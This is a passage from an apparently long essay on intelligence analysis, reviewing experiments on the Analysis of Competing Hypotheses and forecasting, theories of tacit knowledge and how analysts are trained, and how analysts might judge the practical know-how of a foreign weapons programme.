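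Experience can also strengthen a bias. Reyna and colleagues (2014) gave American intelligence agents, college students and other adults 30 choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. They described the same outcomes sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses, just as saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die. The wording swayed the agents more than the students, and the agents were more confident. The researchers attribute this to experienced people relying more on the gist of a situation than on its exact figures. This is a reason for caution about praising experts for grasping the whole, though choosing between gambles is quite different from working out what a foreign army is doing.

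### Did amateurs beat the professionals?

Tetlock and Mellers also led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence community. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) reports that 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Those who did well tended to keep doing well, so their success was not just luck. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. Training in probability and working in a team also improved accuracy.

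Tetlock and Mellers wrote that the best methods from the tournament had "reportedly" beaten professional analysts who had access to secrets, and their source was a newspaper column by David Ignatius. People often leave out that qualification and say that these volunteers beat the analysts. In the same article, Tetlock and Mellers said that their best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods. But the two groups answered different questions, so the scores don't show which was better. For that, both groups would have to forecast the same events on the same days, and researchers would have to combine their forecasts in the same way.

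Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared ordinary American intelligence reports with a classified prediction market, in which analysts bet on the same questions, and found the market substantially more accurate. However, most of the reports did not give numerical probabilities, so the researchers had readers estimate the probability each report implied.

Mandel (2019) points out in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that these readers had also made their own forecasts. Working alone, they were as accurate as the market, and after reading the reports they were slightly more accurate. The probabilities they inferred from the reports were also close to what they already believed, so the study may have measured the readers' accuracy more than the reports'. If the reports did help readers forecast well, the analysts' judgement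 may have been sound but their wording too vague to score.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative experiment on Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) tested 50 British intelligence analysts. Two articles report on it: Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami's *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) and Dhami, Belton and Mandel's *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). Because both use the same analysts, the second does not independently confirm the first.

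The analysts were 28 years old on average, with about 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly chose half of them to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it. The others took the course after the experiment and could solve the problem however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. The analysts read how common each of 12 features was in each tribe, and which of those features the man had. For example, he was under 40, as were 90 per cent of the Conda but only 10 per cent of the Acanda. If the features are independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46 per cent chance that he was Conda, 31 per cent Dengo, 15 per cent Bango and 8 per cent Acanda.

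| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this did not make their answers more accurate. Their average error was larger, though with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The results are compatible with ACH reducing the error by 2 points or increasing it by 11, so the experiment provides no evidence that ACH improves accuracy and only weak evidence that it makes accuracy worse.

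Mandel and colleagues stress that the analysts "left to their own devices" did better, but those analysts also did badly. Someone who ignored all 12 clues and repeated the population shares would have had an average error of less than 10 points, and giving every tribe 25 per cent would have produced an average error of about 14.

Much of the error arose because the analysts' probabilities added up to far more than 100 per cent, although the man could belong to only one tribe. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100, the average error for all 50 fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 reduced it to 9, and averaging in groups of three achieved most of that reduction. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by a similar amount, so the smaller error is not itself evidence of collective wisdom. However, averaging also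 ranked the tribes more accurately when applied to the analysts' figures, but not when applied to the random numbers.

Real cases seldom come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. Their argument is not entirely convincing, because ACH's table might be most useful to someone with scattered reports to organise, and the analysts in this experiment received all their evidence on a few sheets of paper.

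### Other tests of ACH

Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used messier evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence included background checks that made one answer "likely" and informants graded with the Admiralty Code. Participants first gave the probabilities they attached to these words and grades, so the researchers could work out what each person ought to conclude.

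ACH users were no more consistent than non-users, and both groups adjusted their beliefs too little. ACH users also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither answer as support for whichever answer it mentioned. The experiment tested whether people reasoned consistently from their own assumptions, so it could not show whether their answers were true.

In the same article, Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment, in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as though they were independent. They did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. In the border case, an analyst who made this mistake would count the barracks clerk's story three times because three informants repeated it.

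Heuer wanted ACH to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that, in an intelligence scenario, it neither reduced this bias nor stopped the order of the evidence from influencing people. In Maegherman, Ask and colleagues' *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, 191 law students chose questions to ask about a criminal suspect. Those who learned about ACH and those who heard only a general warning about bias both mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a web guide, describes a 2025 study by Otzipka in which people who used ACH became more confident about a suspect's guilt but no more accurate.

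Robert Folker, however, found in 2000 that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). ACH's poor results elsewhere also do not count against every structured technique. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) describes a surveillance exercise in which a technique for defining analytical questions helped people notice important items and improved their accuracy.

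Reviewers have disagreed about whether the experiments show that ACH works. In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed the evidence on 12 core techniques and judged ACH effective and the evidence for it highly credible. Mandel and colleagues rejected this because the early studies were small and mostly measured bias instead of accuracy. One of them, by Lehner and colleagues in 2008, had only 24 participants, and those without analytic experience benefited most. Wilcox and Mandel had more evidence for their 2024 paper, *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*. They found six experiments and concluded that ACH had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, although parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel helped run several of these experiments, but their numbers are public and do not depend on his opinion of ACH.

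Defenders of structured techniques point to other benefits. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, says they help analysts decide in advance which signs to look for and help commanders interpret ambiguous situations. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a pilot study of American intelligence products, found that those using the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes. This could alert a minister to a possibility he or she had not considered, such as a bluff. But analysts may be more likely to use a technique when many outcomes already seem possible, so the technique may not have caused the difference.

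In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) lists three standards that agencies apply: whether the product was accurate, whether the analysts followed the rules of their tradecraft, and whether the product affected a decision. He thinks all three are imperfect. An agency that checks only whether its analysts followed a method correctly could use it for decades without learning whether it works.

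### A failed technique does not vindicate intuition

Evidence that a structured technique fails to help does not show that unaided judgement is good, or that it is good because it is tacit. People who dislike structured techniques sometimes miss these distinctions and take these experiments as support for experienced judgement.

There is fairly strong evidence that ACH does not improve accuracy on the kinds of problem researchers have tried. That evidence does not show whether analysts judge well without ACH. In the tribe experiment, two thirds of the analysts who worked without it chose the wrong tribe.

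The best evidence for good judgement comes from the Canadian forecasts, most of which looked less than six months ahead. Their results give the minister some reason to trust a similar unit on short-term questions. But the analysts had help from managers and colleagues, and Mandel and Barnes did not compare analysts who used structured techniques with analysts who did not, so the results don't show that the unit would have done worse with a checklist.

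None of these studies tested whether tacit knowledge accounted for the good forecasts. The tribe experiment cannot answer that question, because the analysts without ACH were not relying on a sense of the answer that they couldn't put into words. Dhami and colleagues report that 20 of these 25 analysts reorganised the data, 16 of them into a table, and 20 used some kind of scoring rule. The experiment mostly compared a technique the researchers prescribed with techniques the analysts made up themselves.

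A better test would start with experienced analysts who have a good record on a particular task, such as telling real convoys from decoys. Researchers could interview them about their cues, as they did with the nurses, and have newcomers learn the resulting list. If the newcomers then did as well as the experts, the experts' advantage would have been knowledge that nobody had written down yet. If the newcomers did worse, the experts would seem to have something the list left out, though that might only be practice at using the list.

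### Does Polanyi explain why the techniques disappoint?

Robinson thinks structured techniques disappoint because they separate intuition from analysis and keep analysts from seeing the whole. This cannot be the main reason ACH failed in the tribe experiment, because the researchers had invented the tribes, so no analyst had years of experience with them that the table could disrupt.

The way ACH counts inconsistencies is a better explanation. Suppose an analyst marks a feature as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of its members would match the captive. The Acanda, Bango and Conda each get five marks and the Dengo get seven. Because ACH favours the tribe with the fewest marks, she would rank the first three equal and the Dengo last, although the Dengo are really the second most likely. If she gives double marks wherever only one member in ten would match, the scores become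 seven, seven, seven and nine, and the first three still tie. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 analysts with ACH ranked at least two tribes equal, compared with 3 of the 16 others who gave a full ranking.

Leaving out the population shares causes even larger errors. An analyst who weighed all 12 features perfectly but ignored how rare the Acanda are would give them a 36 per cent chance and the Conda 33 per cent, so she would choose the Acanda, the least likely of the four tribes. ACH doesn't prompt analysts to use these shares, and only three of the 25 did.

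Poor design is only part of the explanation, because most of the analysts did not follow the design. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, and 19 also counted the evidence in favour. Only one applied the scoring rule in the same way to every item. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. Half a day may be too little training, and the instructions don't say exactly what "consistent" means. Robinson might suggest that those nine analysts trusted their overall impression over the table, but they may equally have been confused.

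Analysts outside the laboratory also depart from the techniques or avoid them. Trent, Voshell and Patterson reported in 2007 that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. Only about a third of the law students who learned ACH said they had used its table. Coulthart surveyed and interviewed analysts at an American agency and found that training was an important factor in whether they used structured techniques.

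Robinson's explanation fits the repeated-clue experiment better. An analyst who rates one row at a time may well lose sight of the whole by overlooking how the rows are related. But a diagram of who told whom also divides the evidence into pieces, and it shows the connection that the table hides. So the analyst needs a method that records how the pieces are connected, and dividing the evidence is not harmful in itself.

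More recently, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment on the layout of the table. In it, 161 students and staff at a British university saw the same evidence in different forms. Heuer's layout, with hypotheses across the top, did not reduce confirmation bias, but giving each hypothesis its own row did. Reading a paragraph about each hypothesis did not reduce the bias. This counts against a Polanyian explanation that rows help by letting people take in each hypothesis as a whole, since a paragraph should do the same. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so ACH may address a problem that many analysts do not have.

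Some other explicit methods do improve judgement, so explicit procedures do not spoil it in general. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, gave volunteers in the forecasting tournaments less than an hour of training in avoiding common errors of judgement. The training improved their Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four years. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training. Mandel has also taught intelligence analysts to work through probability problems with a simple diagram. Before the lesson, 53 per cent consistently chose the answer they themselves had rated more probable, and afterwards 83 per cent did.

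Structured techniques can also draw on intuition. Kahneman and Klein both like the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. An experienced analyst could use it to raise a worry she had not been able to justify. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want agencies to combine structured techniques with forecasting methods. That would help by producing forecasts that somebody can score.

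Robinson could still be right about experienced analysts working on countries they know well, because the larger experiments used novices or students, or asked about invented tribes. In Lehner's small study, ACH reduced bias among people without analytic experience but not among those who had it, partly because the experienced people were less biased to start with. This fits Robinson's suggestion that the techniques substitute for experience, though the study's 24 participants are too few to show it.

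To test Robinson's explanation, researchers could give veteran and new analysts past cases with the names disguised. Some would use ACH, some would use ACH and then reconsider the case as a whole, and some would use neither. If Robinson is right, ACH alone should harm veterans' judgement more than newcomers', and reconsidering the whole case should undo much of that harm. If both groups make the same mistakes with the ACH table, and adding starting probabilities to it corrects them, the problem is the table's design.

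## Can an analyst's tacit knowledge be taught and passed on?

Suppose Estmark's analyst has a good record of telling military threats from exercises and will retire next year. Her service wants the newcomer to judge Norland's army as well as she does. It could ask her to write down what she knows, or have him work beside her until she leaves. The better choice depends partly on why she hasn't already told him everything. She may never have thought to mention some of it, and she may be unable to put the rest into words.

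### Turning skill into words

The best-known theory of how organisations pass on tacit knowledge comes from management studies. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued that firms create knowledge by converting it back and forth between tacit and explicit forms. Their cycle has four steps:

1. Socialisation: people pick up one another's tacit knowledge by working together.
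2. Externalisation: they put some of it into words, often with the help of a metaphor.
3. Combination: they join those words to other explicit knowledge, for example in a design or a manual.
4. Internalisation: people practise what the manual describes until it becomes tacit knowledge of their own.

Their most famous case is a bread-making machine that the Japanese firm Matsushita could not get to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, went to learn from a hotel's head baker. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, and described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch". They redesigned the machine to imitate it, and the bread improved.

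Gourlay (2000), in *On some cracks in the "engine" of knowledge-creation*, argues that the theory is fundamentally flawed. In his view, nobody can specify tacit knowledge in words, and what people call explicit knowledge is only a representation of knowledge. Polanyi similarly argued that all statements rely on unstated understanding, and the engineers could not have used Tanaka's phrase without knowing something about dough and motors. *Articulating Tacit Knowledge* raises the question of what the phrase did if it did not convert the baker's skill into words. A plausible answer is that the engineers learned from it which movement to look at, then worked out for themselves how a machine could make it.

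Matsushita got a good bread machine without any of its engineers becoming a baker. Estmark's service could likewise get something useful from its analyst's words, even if they don't give the newcomer her skill. If she tells him to check which way the fuel trucks are facing, he will be looking at the right thing, though he still has to learn what is normal.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

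The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying British laboratories that were trying to copy a new laser design, the TEA-laser, in research he first published in 1974. No scientist succeeded by using written sources alone, or by learning from a go-between who had not built one. Even those who learned from a successful builder usually needed extended contact, and they could not tell whether they had learned enough until they tried to make the laser work.

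Collins came to think that the laser case does not prove that some knowledge cannot be written down. Discussing his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), he says that much of what the laser builders had to learn was "relational" tacit knowledge, which stays tacit for no deep reason. For example, somebody may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a learner needs to hear.

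"Somatic" tacit knowledge depends on the abilities and limits of the human body, as in balancing on a bicycle. Scientists can in principle describe it, as Polanyi's rule for cycling shows. "Collective" tacit knowledge is an understanding of how a society does things. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a blog post on Collins's book, gives the example of cycling in traffic, which requires understanding unspoken conventions that vary by place. Collins thinks no foreseeable method will make this kind explicit.

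The Estmark analyst has tacit knowledge of all three kinds:

| Kind | What she knows | How the newcomer might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Norland normally waits for the harvest because many reservists are farmers | She tells him |
| Somatic | How a hospital tent looks in a blurred photograph | He studies hundreds of labelled photographs |
| Collective | What Norland's officers would regard as a provocation | He spends time with people who know that army from inside |

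Most of an analyst's work mixes different kinds of tacit knowledge. She needs a trained eye to pick out a tent, and a sense of the army's customs to see that it is out of place. Collins says the three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to a learner, so a newcomer can't tell from his own confusion whether he lacks a fact or several years of experience. Having him ask many questions first is therefore worthwhile, since some of the answers may take only a sentence.

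Unlike most apprentices, the newcomer has to learn the conventions of two groups, his own ministry and a foreign army (last row of the table). His mentor belongs to the ministry but has only watched the army from outside, which makes her something like the go-betweens in the laser study. Intercepted conversations and talks with defectors would help him, and a posting to the embassy in Norland might too.

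People can sometimes pass on knowledge that nobody can state. Children learn how close to stand to a stranger without anyone giving them a rule. Since Collins wrote about what computers could and could not do, language models have learned many conversational conventions from examples, without programmers writing those conventions down. Whether or not this counts as collective knowledge in his sense, a learner can clearly acquire from examples much that a teacher could not put into a manual.

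### Does the learner get a copy?

Stephen Turner, whose idea of a functional substitute Robinson applied to structured techniques, thinks people who talk about "passing on" tacit knowledge are often wrong to imagine that the learner ends up with what the teacher had. In *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013), he points out that nothing travels directly from one brain to another. A learner sees and hears what other people do, tries it himself, and adjusts when it goes wrong. Even ordinary speech is error-prone, so it would be "little short of magical" if this process gave everyone the same hidden framework.

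In his view, training can make people perform similarly but cannot guarantee that they rely on the same things to do so. Learning from experience probably produces even more variety, because no teacher has designed the feedback to make everyone respond alike. He also mentions American Indians who, once they had horses, became skilled riders by developing their own habits, though they may have learned little or nothing from European traditions of horsemanship.

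If Turner is right, two juniors trained by the Estmark analyst might both flag the field hospital, but for different reasons. One may have learned to notice its size, and the other its position beside the road to the border. Their answers will agree until Norland puts a large hospital somewhere else. The service might not want to remove this difference, because a deception that fools one of them may not fool the other. But a trainer who checks only familiar cases won't find out what each junior has learned.

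Gulick (1998), in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*, objects that Turner's account is "needlessly atomistic" because it explains everything by individual habits. The objection has some merit. Estmark's ministry may have a settled understanding of how alarming the word "likely" is, and an analyst who privately used it differently would be making a mistake. That is hard to explain if the ministry has only a collection of separate habits. Turner replied that anyone who believes in something more than habits has to provide a plausible mechanism for it. Trainers can leave this dispute open, since they can observe only what their students do.

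In a later essay, Gulick makes distinctions that are more useful to a trainer. He separates tacit processes, which are largely unconscious, from tacit knowing, which is conscious even though the person doesn't put it into words. The brain's merging of images from two eyes is a tacit process, and no trainer can teach it by explanation. He also suggests distinguishing the knowledge people have absorbed and keep in long-term memory from the active knowing involved in playing the piano or reading a map.

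The analyst draws on her memories of ten autumns when she notices that this one is different. If the service interviews her before she retires, it may collect much of what she remembers and still miss how she uses it. The interviewer would do better to show her new photographs and ask what she notices, and to have the newcomer try the same photographs before he hears her answer.

### What observers found inside the agencies

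Secrecy makes it hard to study how real analysts learn. Rob Johnston, an anthropologist, got access because the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence hired him. In his 2005 study, based on interviews and observation, he found that analysts had no standard method and often started from what their agency had already written, which favoured its earlier views. They called their methods "tradecraft", which Johnston described as a catch-all for methods that often varied from person to person. He said that the word "purposefully implies a mysterious process learned only by the initiated". Turner would expect this variety. It also suggests that tradecraft may not be a single skill that older analysts have and younger ones need.

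Cooper (2005), in *Curing Analytic Pathologies*, also blamed analysts' habits, tracing the failures over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Iraq's weapons to ingrained practices within the intelligence agencies. He doubted that reorganising them from the top would help. Cooper had worked on projects for several American agencies since the 1990s and served on the staff of the presidential commission that investigated the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. In a 2004 version of his argument, he called intelligence a "craft culture" that works through guilds and apprenticeship, keeps whatever practices have succeeded before, and leaves novices to absorb much of their expertise without formal teaching.

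Cooper drew on long experience and conversations with officials, but he did not compare agencies that trained people in different ways. Fritz Ermarth, a former senior intelligence official, wrote in the foreword that case studies of successes and failures would have strengthened the work, but that an adequate collection did not exist. Cooper's basic worry is still reasonable because apprentices learn their masters' bad habits along with the good ones, as students of the doctor who spread typhoid could have done.

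The most detailed account comes from Nolan (2018), a sociologist and former analyst. *Ethnographic Research in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes her year of fieldwork at the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States created after 2001 so that officers from different agencies would share information. She worked for the CIA from 2007 to 2011 and interviewed 20 colleagues in late 2010. Their average age was about 32, and they had spent about two and a half years at the centre. She could not bring in a recorder, so she took notes by hand, and a CIA board had to approve what she published.

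Nolan found the first weeks bewildering. She often understood her colleagues' words but not what they meant. They told her not to expect to publish a classified paper for several months, perhaps a year. Some employees waited up to six months for access to computer systems. Analysts complained that nobody had written down how to buy a plane ticket for an official trip, and some were unsure what their own jobs were.

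One analyst had worked there for months before she learned about the parking system used during building work. Drivers were supposed to leave their keys on the left rear tyre so an attendant could move their cars. She took hers with her and blocked in a senior official who had to get to a briefing, and an alert about her car appeared on everyone's screen.

Nolan presents such stories as evidence that intelligence work relies heavily on tacit knowledge. But she defines tacit knowledge as anything that people cannot, or do not, pass on effectively through impersonal means such as written instructions. This covers both an analyst's judgement and the rule about car keys, which is relational knowledge that one email could have made explicit. Her examples are strongest as evidence of poor induction for new staff. She also describes judgement, the sense of what "seems right" that people develop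 on the job, but she did not test whether people with more of it reached better conclusions.

Her findings still matter to anyone training analysts, because newcomers who spend months working out which form to fill in have less time to learn about terrorism. CIA managers worried about losing knowledge when people left, and talked about better mentoring and documents recording lessons learned. The documents could cover forms and plane tickets, which would leave mentors more time for cases.

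According to Borek's *Analytic Tradecraft in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017), official standards don't fill the gap either. He interviewed seven American analysts about how they turn a request into a finished product, and concluded that the standards leave out some of the work and some of the people involved. Seven people cannot represent the whole American system, but Nolan's colleagues made similar complaints about unwritten procedures.

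### Should analysis become a profession?

Marrin, who wants to make analysis a formal profession, and Jonathan Clemente, a practising doctor, compared analysis with medicine. Doctors and analysts both form hypotheses from incomplete evidence and have to judge what it means. Clemente says that a substantial part of medical practice is not in any textbook, and that senior doctors pass it on to junior doctors, who pass it on to students. Medicine still has entrance requirements, examinations, specialist boards and journals, so an occupation can be a profession even if it depends on tacit knowledge.

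Marrin's main criticism of crafts is that they don't accumulate knowledge. Skill depends on the individual craftsman, and the next generation may do no better, whereas a profession can collect what its members learn and teach it to everyone who enters. In the late 1990s, a CIA council defined the knowledge and skills required for eleven kinds of analytic work, but the agency did not adopt the resulting standards.

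Ormerod thinks paying attention to tacit knowledge favours professionalisation, but John Gentry, a former CIA analyst, is sceptical of the professionalising movement. The comparison with medicine gives some grounds for doubt. A medical licence reassures patients largely because researchers have tested many of the treatments that doctors learn. If Estmark had introduced a licence for analysts twenty years ago, the examination would probably have included Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which has since done poorly in experiments. Marrin acknowledges that doctors also have more independence than most analysts, whose managers must approve what they write.

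The disagreement arises partly because professionalisation combines several measures that an agency could adopt separately. Tacit knowledge is a good reason to give new analysts something like a hospital residency, in which they handle real cases under supervision. It is a much weaker reason for a written examination or a single set of standards, since these mostly test what people can state. A journal of past cases would help with Marrin's problem of accumulation whether or not its readers were considered professionals. A licence isn't essential either, since the volunteers in the forecasting tournaments improved without one.

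### Hoffman's project course

Second-year graduate students at Mercyhurst University get supervised practice by spending a 14-week semester on a project for an outside client. Hoffman, who teaches the course, describes a class of 11 students whose clients were military intelligence officers from a NATO partner country. The officers wanted to know what a rival had been doing and what this implied about its future activities.

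The students first met with the client to refine the request. They then proposed a list of questions, which had to be short enough to answer by the end of the semester. They divided up the search so that no two people looked for the same thing, and stored what they found in shared folders under standard file names. They also graded each source with the US Army's letter-and-number code.

Next, the students applied several structured techniques. In one, team members wrote down their ideas instead of saying them aloud, so that the most talkative did not dominate. They also questioned their own assumptions. Hoffman illustrates the need for this with the Washington sniper attacks of 2002, when police wrongly assumed they were looking for a white man in a white van. Finally, the students wrote an estimate that gave the likelihood of each predicted action and their confidence in the judgement, and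 presented it to the client.

Most of these procedures are explicit, and a teacher could explain them in a lecture. The project requires students to apply them without exact instructions, for example when deciding whether a client's question is too broad or whether a source deserves a C rather than a B. This is close to Polanyi's example of the learner driver and the manual. Hoffman cites Polanyi on tacit knowledge but describes the course's approach to research as "positivist", and this combination seems to cause no problems in the classroom.

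Hoffman says the clients and students were very satisfied. He did not measure what the students learned, and admits he has not adequately answered his own question of how they acquired tacit knowledge. For future classes, he suggests surveying students before and after the course. That would show whether they feel more capable, but Kahneman felt capable when he was interviewing officer candidates. A more informative test would be to have each student estimate the probabilities of events that will be decided before the end of the semester, and compare their accuracy with that of similar students who had only attended lectures.

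The client's reaction is a poor substitute for such scores. An officer can tell students in April that their report is clear and answers his question, but he may not know for years whether they were right about the rival. Students who get quick feedback on presentation and almost none on accuracy will mainly learn to write reports that clients like.

### AI and the junior analyst

Some writers on intelligence worry that generative AI will interfere with this kind of learning. Pfaff argues that when analysts write with an AI system, juniors may have fewer of the conversations with mentors that help them learn to think analytically and develop judgement. In Estmark, the newcomer might once have taken a rough draft to the analyst, who would have asked why he had ignored the harvest. Now he can ask an AI system to improve the draft first. The analyst receives a fluent draft, corrects a date and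 sends it on, and the newcomer never learns that he overlooked the harvest.

Pili adds that inexperienced analysts cannot judge what the machine produces. Together, the two arguments imply that juniors need judgement to use the system well but get less practice at developing it. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, agrees that many analysts lack the understanding to evaluate these tools, but proposes a more explicit remedy. He wants courses that teach analysts to ask what questions a tool can address, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents. These courses would also help experienced analysts, who may know Norland's army very well without knowing how a system produced its estimate.

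Pfaff and Ellison offer arguments rather than data on how analysts learn. Ellison notes that even in optimistic assessments, the effects of AI on analysts' thinking are uncertain. AI could instead improve mentoring. A system could answer many of the routine questions that frustrated Nolan's colleagues, if somebody had recorded the answers, and mentors could use the time saved for harder questions. It could also give juniors hundreds of past cases to practise on and show them immediately how each one turned out, which few mentors have time to do.

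An agency could test Pfaff's worry by randomly assigning new analysts to work with or without AI help for their first year and recording how much time each spent with a mentor. They would all then judge the same unfamiliar cases twice, once without AI and once with AI outputs containing some planted errors. The unaided round would show whether those who had relied on AI had learned less. The agency could also test Pili's point by giving the same outputs to veterans and counting how many of the planted errors each group caught.

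## How should analysts assess the tacit knowledge of a weapons programme?

Analysts sometimes have to estimate how much tacit knowledge other people have. Suppose that a year after the border crisis, Estmark discovers that Norland has a secret programme to build a kind of weapon it has never made. Norland's scientists have read the published research, bought equipment and materials, and obtained a foreign design. The minister asks how soon Norland will have a working weapon.

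An analyst can count much of what a weapons programme has. Equipment leaves invoices and shipping records, buildings appear in satellite photographs, and anyone can read published research. Practical know-how leaves fewer traces, because it includes skills like noticing that a part looks wrong or knowing what to try after a failure. An analyst who lists only what she can count, and finds it all there, may conclude that the programme has nearly finished when its scientists still lack the know-how they need.

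An example with invented figures illustrates how much experience could matter. Suppose a team must complete ten stages of work in order. An experienced team has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each stage, while a team with the same documents and equipment but no experience has a 50 per cent chance. The experienced team then has about a 35 per cent chance of completing all ten stages without a failure (0.9 to the power of ten), and the inexperienced team has a chance of about one in a thousand.

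But a team that fails can usually try again. On average, the experienced team will need about 11 attempts to complete the ten stages, and the inexperienced team 20. If each attempt takes three months, the experienced team will take just under three years and the inexperienced team five. A lack of know-how can therefore make quick success very unlikely but delay the weapon by only a couple of years. The delay will be shorter if the team learns from its failures, and longer if each failure uses up scarce material or nobody can work out what went wrong.

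### Revolution or evolution?

Kathleen Vogel, who studies the social side of science and technology, thinks American assessments of biological weapons have focused too much on what analysts can count. *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (Vogel, 2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, contrasts two models of how biotechnology develops. Gerald Epstein of the Department of Homeland Security and the British sociologist Paul Martin had presented them at a London workshop the year before.

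| | "Biotech revolution" | "Biotech evolution" |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts track | Published research, materials, equipment and their spread | Hands-on skills, teamwork, management and local conditions |
| What drives change | Mainly the technology | Technical, social and economic factors together |
| Expected pace | Steady or exponential growth | Slow and uneven, often taking decades |
| Expected threat | Grows rapidly | Depends on who is trying, and where |

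Vogel prefers the evolution model. One of her examples is a 2002 experiment in which virologists in New York State made polio virus from commercially available materials. Their published description caused alarm because it seemed to show that anyone could do the same. But according to Vogel, the virologists succeeded only after learning to judge part of the work by eye and touch. People without that skill have failed to repeat the experiment, even with written instructions and free access to the materials. In another example, a private institute announced in 2008 that it had built the genome of a small bacterium. The work took ten researchers several years, with help from three specialist companies.

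Both examples show that reading a paper is a poor substitute for being able to do what it describes. They are weaker evidence about the future, because both teams were doing something for the first time, and later teams often find the same thing easier. Vogel also reports that new biotechnology has typically taken 35 years to become useful, though she acknowledges that this figure comes from commercial products. Unlike someone building a weapon, a company has to satisfy regulators and customers, so the figure could overstate how long a weapon would take.

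The two models are largely compatible, since materials can spread quickly while the skill to use them spreads slowly, and an analyst could track both. The choice between the models matters most when she has to predict what a particular group can do with what it has bought. Using the evolution model, she would ask who is in the laboratory, who trained them and whether the equipment works there.

How a programme is organised also matters. Vogel and Knight (2014), in *Analytic Outreach for Intelligence*, describe research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compared the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. The Soviet programme was larger and lasted about 60 years, compared with 25 for the American one, but she judged it less successful at using what its own scientists knew. Soviet managers divided the work into secret compartments, whereas an American scientist who developed something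 moved with it to the next stage and helped the people there with any problems. The few Soviet institutes whose managers relaxed this system did better than the rest.

That last comparison is the most informative, because the two countries differed in many other ways that might explain the results. It also suggests that secrecy hinders a programme's own work. If Norland's managers forbid their teams to talk to one another, Estmark will find it harder to learn what the teams are doing, but the teams will also find it harder to learn from one another.

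### Why bring in outsiders?

American agencies have tended to respond to worries about biological weapons by recruiting more technical experts. In 2006, for example, the office that oversees American intelligence created a panel of outside specialists in biology and biological weapons. Vogel found no indication that the panel included historians or social scientists.

An experienced biologist may be a poor judge of how hard a procedure is. Vogel cites the science scholar David Gooding, who observed that once researchers master a procedure, the skills it requires "drop out of the account" they give of it. Polanyi's theory would predict this, since an expert attends *from* those skills to the result. A virologist who has done something for twenty years may sincerely tell the analyst that it is easy. An outsider could get a more useful answer by asking what went wrong the last time a student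 tried it.

Vogel makes two main proposals. One is a red team, a group of outsiders who challenge the agency's usual technical approach. It would study particular people working in particular places, including their training, their management and how they adapt techniques to local conditions. The other is a permanent team of analysts from different disciplines who would share responsibility for a piece of work. She wants such analysts to find out how long people take to acquire the relevant skills, how they pass them on, what prevents this, and why projects fail.

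Her proposals are reasonable, but a red team whose members all study tacit knowledge will probably find tacit barriers everywhere. Estmark would do better to include an engineer whose job is to look for ways round them. NC State describes a later study by Vogel and Beverly Tyler of mixed teams in American intelligence. Tyler says she and Vogel found all of them valuable, but the minister would also want to know whether mixed teams make more accurate assessments.

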